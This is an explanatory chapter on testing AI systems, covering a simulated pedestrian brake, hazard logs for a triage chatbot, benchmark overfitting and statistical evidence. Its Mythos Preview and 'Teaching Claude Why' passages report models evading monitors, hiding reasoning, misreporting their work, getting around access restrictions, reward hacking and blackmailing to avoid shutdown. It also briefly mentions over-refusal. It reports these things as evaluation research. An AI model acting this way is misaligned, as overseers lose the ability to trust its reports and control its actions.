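All the images came from a driving simulator. Its library had eight suitable human figures, and the team simulated each one making the same 616 movements, crossing the road or walking along it at different speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects that should not trigger the brake.

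The team assigned different human figures to each data set, because video frames from one simulator look so alike that a random split would have made the test too easy. The training images showed three adults, and the verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Engineers who had not helped build the network ran the verification tests on 208,884 images.

### What the component tests found

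To score a detection, the team compared the box drawn by the network with the correct box from the simulator:

overlap score = area that the boxes share / total area that they cover together

A detection counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and as false otherwise. A badly drawn box around a real child therefore counted as a false detection, even though the car would be right to brake, so false detections by the network are not the same as ghost braking by the car.

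The table gives the verification results for the network alone and for the network with its guard, the program that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Measure | Limit in the requirements | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
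| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the network made twice as many false detections as the requirements allow. About half were pyramids it mistook for people, and the rest were mostly poorly drawn boxes around children. The guard corrected this. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learned to do this only on the training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and the system rejects the detection when the error is large. The guard rejected every plain shape in the verification data.

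The guard also rejected some real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. The overall miss rate was still well under the 7% limit, but 2.3% of five-image sequences contained more than one miss, and the original requirement allows only 1%. When Borg and colleagues report the results, they use a limit of 3% instead and count the requirement as met. Under the original 1% limit, neither version of the component meets all four limits, because the version with the guard has too many sequences with repeated misses and the version without it makes too many false detections.

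### Looking at slices of the data

An average can hide a weakness that affects only some cases, so the team also scored the component on slices of the data, such as women, children and running pedestrians. Pedestrians partly outside the picture were the hardest to detect. The network found 84% of them without the guard and 78% with it. This slice had only 1,031 images, so it barely affected the overall score. But detecting people at the edge of the picture matters a great deal for braking, because they may be about to step into the road.

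The component also had trouble identifying children, though nearly all of the trouble was with distant ones. It identified 99.4% of children within 80 metres, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets the requirements even for this "most troublesome" group.

Their published results suggest a more serious problem with the road worker. The guard added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them (92%) were in the slice for men. The road worker was the only man in the verification data. Each of the three figures went through the same movements, so each appeared in about a third of the images. The miss rate for the road worker within 50 metres therefore works out at between 8% and 9%, which is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is only 3.2%.

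The guard was probably trained on examples of people in ordinary clothes, so work clothing was unfamiliar to it. Reflective clothing caused a similar problem for some production cars in AAA's night tests.

### Testing the whole brake

The team next connected the component to the simulated radar and brakes. The pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, combined with the car's speed, gave 2,430 possible scenarios. The team ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, occurred together at least once. Another 13 scenarios used plain shapes. The team then repeated the tests with small random changes.

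SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the road worker, and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, someone ran towards the car from 20 metres away and was struck at almost its original speed of 58 km/h, which would probably have killed them. Both runs passed the component's test, which required only that the brake engage.

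Four successful runs with the road worker are also weak reassurance, because the system is designed to ignore an object in every later image once the guard has rejected it. A single mistake about a real person could therefore prevent the car from braking at all.

Borg and colleagues limit their claim to the simulator and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They single out coverage of objects that should not trigger the brake as a weakness of simulated data. A simulated road contains only what someone puts there, and the data included no deer, road signs or blowing plastic bags. The low rate of false detections applies to simulated scenes with people and five plain shapes. All pedestrians also shared one radar signature, and the team warns that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

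### A 24-hour check on an unfinished model

SMIRK's testers knew what the component was for and could set a limit for each of its tasks. Testers of an unfinished general-purpose model also have to look for behaviour that nobody has specified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes such a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company released in April 2026 to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

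Anthropic had previously let its staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready, including as a coding agent with access to some of the company's own systems. Mythos Preview's abilities had grown so much during training that Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its agent tools for 24 hours. During that time, only a small group could test it, to find out whether it might act against the company from inside its systems.

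Specialists in alignment (whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions), security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included:

- an automated behavioural audit, and a second version with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards, and of whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities
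- a measurement of how well it could reason without writing anything down
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents
- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to make it steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning unwanted aims it pursued consistently across situations. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

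The check also gave early signs of problems that later tests confirmed. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes its plans harder to inspect. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

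### What the check missed

The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the check, when staff were using the model under monitoring. While trying to finish difficult tasks, early versions sometimes got around access restrictions or exposed internal material, and in rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. It attributes them to reckless attempts to complete the assigned task rather than to a hidden goal. The incidents therefore do not directly contradict the check's main finding, but they show that a model can cause serious trouble without a hidden goal.

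Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The auditing model had difficulty faking the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. That behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many sessions to see it. A small test group was safer but reduced the variety of tasks. The deadline encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures. The replay used real requests but could not fully reproduce a live session, in which each action changes what the agent encounters next.

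Some warning signs had appeared earlier, but Anthropic did not know how much they mattered. During training, the model had found ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly, and the company could not tell whether this would carry over to real work. A review of several hundred thousand sampled training sessions flagged attempts to gain extra access in about 0.2% of them.

Tests that isolated the model's choices were also misleadingly reassuring, because they counted bad choices without measuring how much damage each could do. On these tests, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did take unwanted actions less often, but its greater skill made the remaining ones more consequential. Staff also gave it harder tasks, more access and less supervision.

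Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse check on the most acute risks and plans to repeat it for future models. It intends to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that technical problems do not use up the 24 hours, and to run more of the tests inside the tools that staff use. These changes should make the sessions more realistic, but restricting access will still make it harder to test a wide variety of uses.

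### From snapshot to final model

Anthropic changed the training several times in response to such behaviour. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but the company has not seen it cause incidents as severe as those. The early findings therefore overstated the final model's faults, partly because Anthropic had used them to correct the training.

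Results from outside evaluators need the same care. Andon Labs, a testing company, told early versions to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting and found them more aggressive than two previous Claude models. Another early version compared well with competitors' models on Petri, the open-source auditing tool. Anthropic expects the final model to be more robust than that version, but repeating the comparison with the final model would provide stronger evidence.

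Tests of ability raise a different problem, because they can underestimate the final model. Outside evaluators gave an early snapshot several simulated computer networks to attack. It completed one that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done, but failed on another that imitated industrial equipment. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The evaluation therefore established a minimum level of ability. The final model can probably carry out the attacks that the snapshot completed, and with more training or a higher text limit it may also succeed where the snapshot failed.

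Some tests take too long to repeat for every snapshot. To study whether Mythos Preview could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic ran lengthy trials in which experts and other participants used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards. It then used quicker automated tests to check that this snapshot and the released model had similar abilities. This is a sensible way to apply the trial results to the released model, but only if the quicker tests can detect differences between the two versions. Two models that both score near the maximum may still differ, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview reached the ceiling on many of its objectively scored tests.

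Developers can also test the material they train with. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a check of training environments, the artificial tasks in which a model earns rewards. Before training, the company looked for loopholes that would reward the wrong behaviour. It found and fixed many problems but missed others, and the model trained on some of the faulty tasks. Anthropic has not measured what share of these faults the check catches.

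### Why a good result may not carry over

Even an accurate component can perform poorly once engineers combine it with other parts. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images. The car can compensate by using the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be wrong only 5.8% of the time. But consecutive images look alike, so a detector that misses someone once is likely to miss them again.

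SMIRK's results make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. With the guard, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The measured figure was 2.3%, around six times as high. Designers who relied on the single-image score would have greatly overestimated the benefit of combining images.

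Safeguards also have several parts, and a test may cover only one of them. Anthropic (2026) revised its risk update to clarify that a red-team exercise had tested one key component of its training monitor rather than the full system. Even a reliable monitor helps little if its warnings sit in a queue, a hazard Carlucci and colleagues identified.

Inputs can change too, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car with a daylight-only detector should measure the light and return control to the driver when it falls too low. Smaller changes can also matter. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two driving simulators.

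A language model's input includes everything that has already happened in the session, so tests that always begin with a clean session can miss some behavior. For example, Mythos Preview rarely undermined safeguards on its own initiative. But when outside evaluators began a session with text in which it appeared to have started doing so, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

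Further training can change behaviour that earlier tests found acceptable. Anthropic describes how rewarding a model for one narrow fault can lead to different and possibly more dangerous faults elsewhere. Training examples that look harmless individually can also have a bad combined effect. For example, too many examples of refusals may teach a model to turn down reasonable requests. Developers therefore need to repeat important tests after further training, even when that training targets an unrelated skill.

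A model given new tools can cause harm by carrying out a mistaken command that a chatbot would only suggest. The model's settings and safeguards also matter. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model, so a test of one may not apply fully to the other.

Finally, some failures are too rare for a short test to find reliably. Monitoring of internal use found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in every million of Mythos Preview's outputs, and a day of testing could easily miss it. Anthropic also reported rare cases in which a later model, Mythos 5.1, worked around safety measures during internal use. Monitored use can reveal such failures because it covers far more sessions and involves real tasks. But the failures then happen on real systems, so the model needs the same restricted access and undo periods as the database agent.

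## Turning findings into requirements and design changes

Finding a failure in a workshop, a red-team session or monitored use makes a system safer only if someone then works out the cause, chooses a remedy and checks that it works. Engineers track this work in a hazard log, which records each known hazard, its causes, the measures against it and its status. *System Safety*, a US Department of Defense page, lists eight elements in the department's safety process for military equipment. Identifying hazards is only the second, and the later ones include assessing the risk, reducing it, verifying the reduction and formally accepting whatever risk remains.

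### One finding from discovery to closure

Suppose a company builds a triage assistant, a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or treat themselves at home. In a red-team session, a nurse types: "It's like someone's done a belt up round my chest, and I've come over all clammy." These could be signs of a heart attack, but the assistant suggests an antacid. The finished entry in the hazard log might look like this:

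| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant suggested an antacid to someone who described a "belt" round the chest and clammy skin |
| Hazard | The assistant treats an emergency as a minor complaint |
| Cause | Nearly all the training examples about heart attacks use clinical terms |
| Severity | Catastrophic: a delay can kill |
| Frequency before the changes | About 36 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages |
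| Safety requirement | For at least 98% of messages that describe heart attack symptoms in everyday words, the system advises calling an ambulance or connects the person to a nurse within five minutes |
| Design changes | New training examples in everyday words, and a rule that brings in a nurse |
| Test of the changes | The system met the requirement on 497 of 500 new messages (99.4%) |
| Remaining risk | About 0.7 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages |
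| Status | Closed. Reopen after a similar incident or a change to the model |

The log separates the finding from the hazard because a hazard can have several causes. A spelling mistake or a poor translation could also lead the assistant to treat an emergency as minor.

To find the cause, the team changes one detail at a time. When they replace the mention of a belt with "chest pain", the assistant recommends an ambulance in all ten runs, so the wording is the problem. The team then finds that clinicians wrote almost all the examples about heart attacks in the training data.

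The red-team session cannot show how often this happens, so the team turns to records of ordinary use. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 messages describe a possible heart attack, that 40% of those contain no clinical term, and that the assistant misses 30% of these. The expected rate is:

0.003 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.00036, or 36 missed emergencies per 100,000 messages

The requirement covers everyday language in general, because a fix for the word "belt" would not help someone who says a lorry has parked on their chest. The team also needs to set a limit on false alarms, because an assistant could catch every emergency simply by sending everyone to hospital.

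The team first retrains the model on descriptions by people without medical training. The new version handles 485 of 500 new messages correctly, or 97%, which falls just short of the requirement. Of the 15 people it fails, 12 mention their chest, arm or jaw. The team therefore adds a rule that if a message contains any of these words, the assistant cannot recommend home treatment until a nurse has read the conversation. Because the team designed this rule around failures in those 500 messages, it needs 500 different ones for the next test. The system fails on three of them.

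Three failures in 500 is 0.6%, which gives the remaining risk in the table. This estimate is rough because, with so few failures, the true rate could be almost three times as high. It also assumes the test messages resemble real ones and nurses recognise every emergency they see. A senior clinician outside the development team decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records the reasons. The clinician should also consider the nurses' extra workload, since a long queue would create a new hazard.

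### The order of remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by preference. For US military programmes, the ranking appears in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the standard that guides the eight-element process. According to the summary on AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, engineers should eliminate a hazard if possible, ideally by choosing a different design, and otherwise reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The older *MIL-STD-882C* puts design first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training.

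Measures that depend on people come last because people make mistakes and trained staff leave. AcqNotes adds that a programme needs a specific waiver to rely on a written warning alone against a hazard in either of the two most severe categories.

The table gives rough equivalents for AI.

| Remedy | Equivalent for an AI system | Example for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Leave out a capability | The assistant collects symptoms for a nurse and gives no advice |
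| Change the design or limit the use | Change the training data, or narrow who can use the system and for what | The company adds everyday descriptions, or limits the service to repeat prescriptions |
| Add a safeguard | Put a filter or an independent check around the model | A rule brings in a nurse when someone mentions their chest |
| Warn the user | Display notices, write instructions and train staff | A banner tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance |

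The banner is weak because someone who thinks they have indigestion may not recognise their discomfort as "chest pain", which is also why the model failed. Leaving out medical advice removes this hazard, but also most of the benefit of an automated service. People might wait longer for help, which could be dangerous too.

Narrowing access can work well. Anthropic concluded that the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview lowered the risks from outside use so much that its risk report did not need to analyse them. But the limit has to actually restrict use, and if the triage company merely asks people not to describe urgent symptoms, it has only added another warning.

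The order needs care with machine learning. Retraining ranks above a safeguard because it is a design change, but it usually makes a failure less common without ruling it out. A simple rule outside the model may be more dependable, as with the undo period for the database agent. But Weidinger and colleagues note that filters for harmful content can remove a disproportionate amount of material from some social groups, so the triage team should check whether its rule works for people who write in dialect or in a second language.

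### Why a test loses value as designers use it

The triage team used new messages for its second test because a test becomes less informative once its scores have influenced the design. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test or reads its questions.

Suppose the team produces 20 versions of the assistant and tests each on the same 200 urgent messages. All the versions are equally good, and in the long run each would recognise 90% of such messages. On any particular 200, chance pushes some scores up and others down. The typical deviation is:

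√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version scores about 94%. It will recognise 90% of new messages, like all the others. If the pass mark is 94%, a single version has a 3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 48%.

In practice, versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores move together and the effect is smaller. A longer test also reduces the exaggeration, but halving it would take four times as many messages.

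Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on 14 public benchmarks. They ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks, then scored them again on the other half. The error in the top model's score averaged 2.4 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.7. The effect is smaller on a full benchmark, which has twice as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the two leading models' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. An error of that size still matters, because seven of the top score's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller.

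Developers can also take advantage of luck by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

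### Training on or near the test

Training on similar material can inflate a score much more. Singh and colleagues trained models with different proportions of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Some of this gain is real if people will use the model for the kinds of requests found on the Arena, but it is not a general improvement.

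Sometimes a test gets into the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. One task required a setting that the instructions never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and now favours privately written tests. The statistical correction by Xu and colleagues would not solve this, since it adjusts for luck, not prior exposure.

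*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in safety training. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than accidental rewards for such behaviour during training. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the models in the dilemmas could use tools and act on their own.

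They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the harmful option in 22% of test runs. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training of this kind did not improve the model's results on held-out audits of its wider behaviour.

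A different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. They produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Without that assessment, the two remedies would have looked equally good.

### Protecting a test

The main protection is a held-out test, whose content and results nobody has used to design or train the system. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use one when software searches automatically for the best prompt or settings. After the search, developers freeze a shortlist of candidates. They then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to measure its performance. In experiments with eleven models, this sometimes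 changed the conclusion about whether tuning had been worthwhile.

Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. If the triage team submits 20 versions and learns only their scores, it can still choose one that scored well by chance. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend setting a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and publishing every score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of criteria for reporting evaluations, covers how evaluators protect held-out questions, control access to them and replace them over time.

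Replacement questions have to differ substantially from the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that a noticeable share of each month's prompts on Chatbot Arena were exact or near copies of earlier prompts. For the triage assistant, the evaluators could ask people who have not seen the old messages to describe their symptoms.

Outside evaluators can help keep a test secret, but they may need access to a confidential model. Google DeepMind (2026) ran a pilot that used encryption to hide the weights of a Gemini model from the evaluator and the test prompts from Google.

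Weidinger and colleagues call for clearly separating development evaluations, which guide designers, from assurance evaluations, which support judgements about safety. Their reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Designers tend to try to improve any score they see often. The researchers therefore want different people to build and evaluate the system, and they want assurance tests that developers can neither see nor reconstruct. Independent evaluators would make this separation easier.

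Google DeepMind, where these researchers worked, adopted a version of this for its Gemini models. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers could run development evaluations regularly. Assurance evaluations took place before release decisions and used prompts that the development team could not see.

Withholding test details gives designers less help. Google passes only high-level insights from its assurance evaluations back into training. With feedback like that, the triage designers might learn that their assistant does badly on heart symptoms described in everyday language, but not which messages it failed on. They would have to find their own examples before they could trace the cause. The evaluators could compromise by handing over some of the failed messages, removing them from the held-out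 test and writing new ones. This gives designers the detail they need, but it requires a steady supply of new cases. If a fault could be fatal, withholding its details to protect the test would be hard to justify.

Anthropic uses separate material for each part of a repair. When an audit or a monitor reveals a problem, developers build a small test that recreates it and use that test to adjust the fix. They take the training data for the fix from a different kind of scenario, and they do not train the model directly against the audits and monitors. After the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, the company designed new training tasks without checking them against its evaluations. These tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding the unwanted behaviour. Rewarding it for finishing the job too might have taught it to misbehave less visibly.

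Such separation can fail by accident. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error let the software that assigns rewards read the model's written reasoning. Training may therefore have encouraged reasoning that looks good, which would make that reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for at least two independent errors of this kind ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood's guess, made from outside the company, is that checking 100 random samples would probably have exposed the larger error. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report did not rely heavily on the written reasoning.

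### Which results survive a change

Every remedy also changes a system that engineers have already tested. To decide which tests to repeat, they use change impact analysis, in which they list what has changed, trace what depends on it and identify the test results it could affect. The table shows this analysis for two changes to the triage assistant.

| Existing evidence | After adding the nurse rule | After retraining or replacing the model |
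|---|---|---|
| Severity of a missed heart attack | Keep | Keep |
| List of hazards | Review for new hazards, such as a long queue | Review for new abilities and behaviour |
| Tests of the model alone | Keep | Repeat |
| Tests of the nurse rule alone | None yet, so test it | Keep |
| Tests of the whole assistant | Repeat | Repeat |
| Study of how patients understand the advice | Repeat for the handover to a nurse | Repeat if the wording or tone differs |

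The severity rating remains valid whatever software the company uses, because it depends on what a heart attack does to a patient. Tests of the nurse rule remain valid after retraining because the rule only looks for certain words in the patient's message.

Tracing effects inside the model is much harder. In ordinary software, engineers can often see which parts of the program use a changed function. But retraining a model can affect unrelated skills. Adding heart attack examples, for instance, could make it worse at recognising strokes. The team should therefore repeat all its tests of the model, starting with the most severe hazards.

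Past failures in the hazard log make useful repeat tests because they show whether an old fault has returned. They are a poor measure of performance on new cases, since the designers have already worked on those failures. The team should compare individual answers as well as totals. Two versions may each get 190 of 200 messages right but fail on a different ten, and the new failures may be more dangerous.

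Evidence from an earlier model can still be useful when a new model resembles it. Google DeepMind (2026) judged that its risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 remained relevant to Gemini Robotics ER 2, but it ran new safety evaluations. Anthropic was somewhat reassured about Mythos Preview because earlier models had shown no sign of consistently pursuing harmful goals. It gave this argument less weight than before, since the increase in ability was larger than between previous releases.

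### When a supplier updates the model

The triage company may not control when its model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which the supplier may update without notice. The triage company may then be running a different system from the one it tested, even though it has not changed its own software.

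The best defence is a contract that gives the company a fixed version of the model and enough warning before the supplier withdraws it. The company can also send the model the same set of messages every day and investigate if the answers suddenly change. This will catch large changes, but it could miss one that affects only rare symptoms.

When the supplier updates the model, the company should treat the new version as a replacement model and repeat the tests in the last column of the table before patients use it. The company usually cannot see what the supplier changed, so it has little basis for skipping any of these tests. The supplier's test results may help the company decide what to test first, but they are unlikely to cover this assistant's instructions, patients and nurse rule. If the new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the company needs another way to run the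 service, such as sending every message to a nurse.

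## Evaluating the finished system against fixed criteria

After the repairs and repeat tests, someone has to decide whether the system is ready for release. For this decision, evaluators test one finished version against a claim and pass marks they wrote down beforehand.

Medical trials offer a clear model. IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers locked the whole system before the study began. They had discussed the pass marks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The program had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity).

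The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. An independent reading centre used separate, better images to establish who had the disease. The program detected the disease in 87.2% of the people who had it and gave a negative result for 90.7% of those who did not. The FDA authorised it for use without a doctor checking its results.

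### Writing the plan

For the triage assistant, a plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frozen configuration | One saved version of the model, with its standing instructions, settings and nurse rule |
| Claim | When adults describe an emergency in English, the system treats it as minor less than 1% of the time |
| Measures | Share of emergencies missed, and share of minor complaints sent to emergency care |
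| Pass marks | 95% upper limits below 1% for missed emergencies and below 10% for false alarms |
| Cases | 300 emergencies and 1,000 minor complaints, drawn at random from real conversations that the developers have not seen |
| Safeguards | The full system must pass. Evaluators also test the model without the nurse rule |
| Grading | Two doctors outside the development team, with a third to settle disagreements |
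| Decision | Release only if the system meets both pass marks |

The frozen configuration includes everything around the model, because the surroundings can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored tests on six leading models. The models answered either directly or through a scaffold, software that organises a model's work on a task. One scaffold divides each question among several workers and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, but the effect varied greatly between models. On questions about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

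The format of the questions also affected scores. One model's score on a bias test rose from 90% to 99% when the same questions came without multiple-choice answers. The model had not changed, so Gringras attributes such gaps to how the tests measure safety. A company releasing a chatbot should therefore test it with open questions in the software its customers will use.

Evaluators can learn what patients will experience by testing the system with the nurse rule on. Turning off this safeguard then shows how much safety depends on the nurses. If the model alone misses 5% of emergencies, patients face that rate whenever the connection to the nurses fails. For a model with dangerous abilities, testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by getting past them.

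The plan also has to specify how uncertainty affects the decision. IDx-DR's measured sensitivity passed the 85% mark, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. A newer program, AEYE-DS, met a stricter standard in its first study because its lower confidence limits also exceeded the goals. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, set goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the lower limits were 83.3% and 88.2%. In two further studies with fewer participants, the lower limits for sensitivity were 79% and 80%.

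Evaluators also need a rule for missing results. In the IDx-DR trial, 40 participants had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues published this worst case alongside the main result.

### Why the criteria come first

Suppose the triage assistant misses 1% of emergencies, which is slightly too many. It still has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 emergencies without a miss. If it misses one, the team might add 173 more. One miss in 473 would be good enough if the team had planned a test of that size from the start. But if the team extends the test only after a failure, the assistant's chance of wrongly passing rises from 4.9% to 7.5%, and every further extension raises it again.

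Changing the scoring can have a larger effect. Gringras used a language model to judge most open answers, then checked how the results would have differed with a simple program that looks for refusal wording. In four of five exploratory comparisons, the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated a finding. A team that saw both sets of scores before choosing a scoring method could choose the one that supported the conclusion it wanted.

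*Evaluation Cards* asks evaluators to register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules publicly before they run a test. They should also check that the questions and scoring code work, and write down what result they expect. Gringras describes such registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

A team can still correct a mistake after registration. Gringras discovered that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy tested factual recall instead. Gringras kept them as a comparison, added a proper sycophancy test and disclosed the change in an addendum, so readers can judge it for themselves.

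*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's view that current evaluations do not allow a fixed set of numerical measures for dangerous abilities. That company relies on expert deliberation instead. The reviewers reply that it could still publish the tests and thresholds it currently uses, and set them cautiously until better ones exist. This seems right. Experts may need to interpret an unfamiliar result, but if they set the standard only after seeing it, outsiders cannot tell whether they chose the standard to fit the result.

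Statistical methods can also allow for repeated looks at the data, provided the team chooses the method in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops one for deciding when to stop looking for new types of failure. It gives an upper limit that remains valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. Good's estimate, described earlier, applies only to a single look at a fixed number of sessions.

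They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. On average, testers needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new type of failure.

### What a clean result can show

When a system passes every test, its failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the system fails at a rate p, and the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

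upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be less than 5% likely.

For 300 tests the bound is 0.99%, and for 30,000 it is 0.01%. If 100,000 people a year describe an emergency to the triage assistant, a clean result on 300 cases is compatible with nearly 1,000 missed emergencies a year, and one on 30,000 cases with about ten.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. An assistant that misses one emergency in 1,000 would fail the 300-case test 26% of the time. The longer plan, which allows one miss in 473 cases, would reject it 8% of the time while giving the same protection against accepting a bad assistant.

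Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answers to them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, wants developers to publish this figure instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs.

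Very rare failures are out of reach for most tests. If a failure occurs once in ten million uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

More than nine times out of ten, the testers would see no failures, but a popular service with ten million uses a day would produce about one a day.

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its standard. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

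This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

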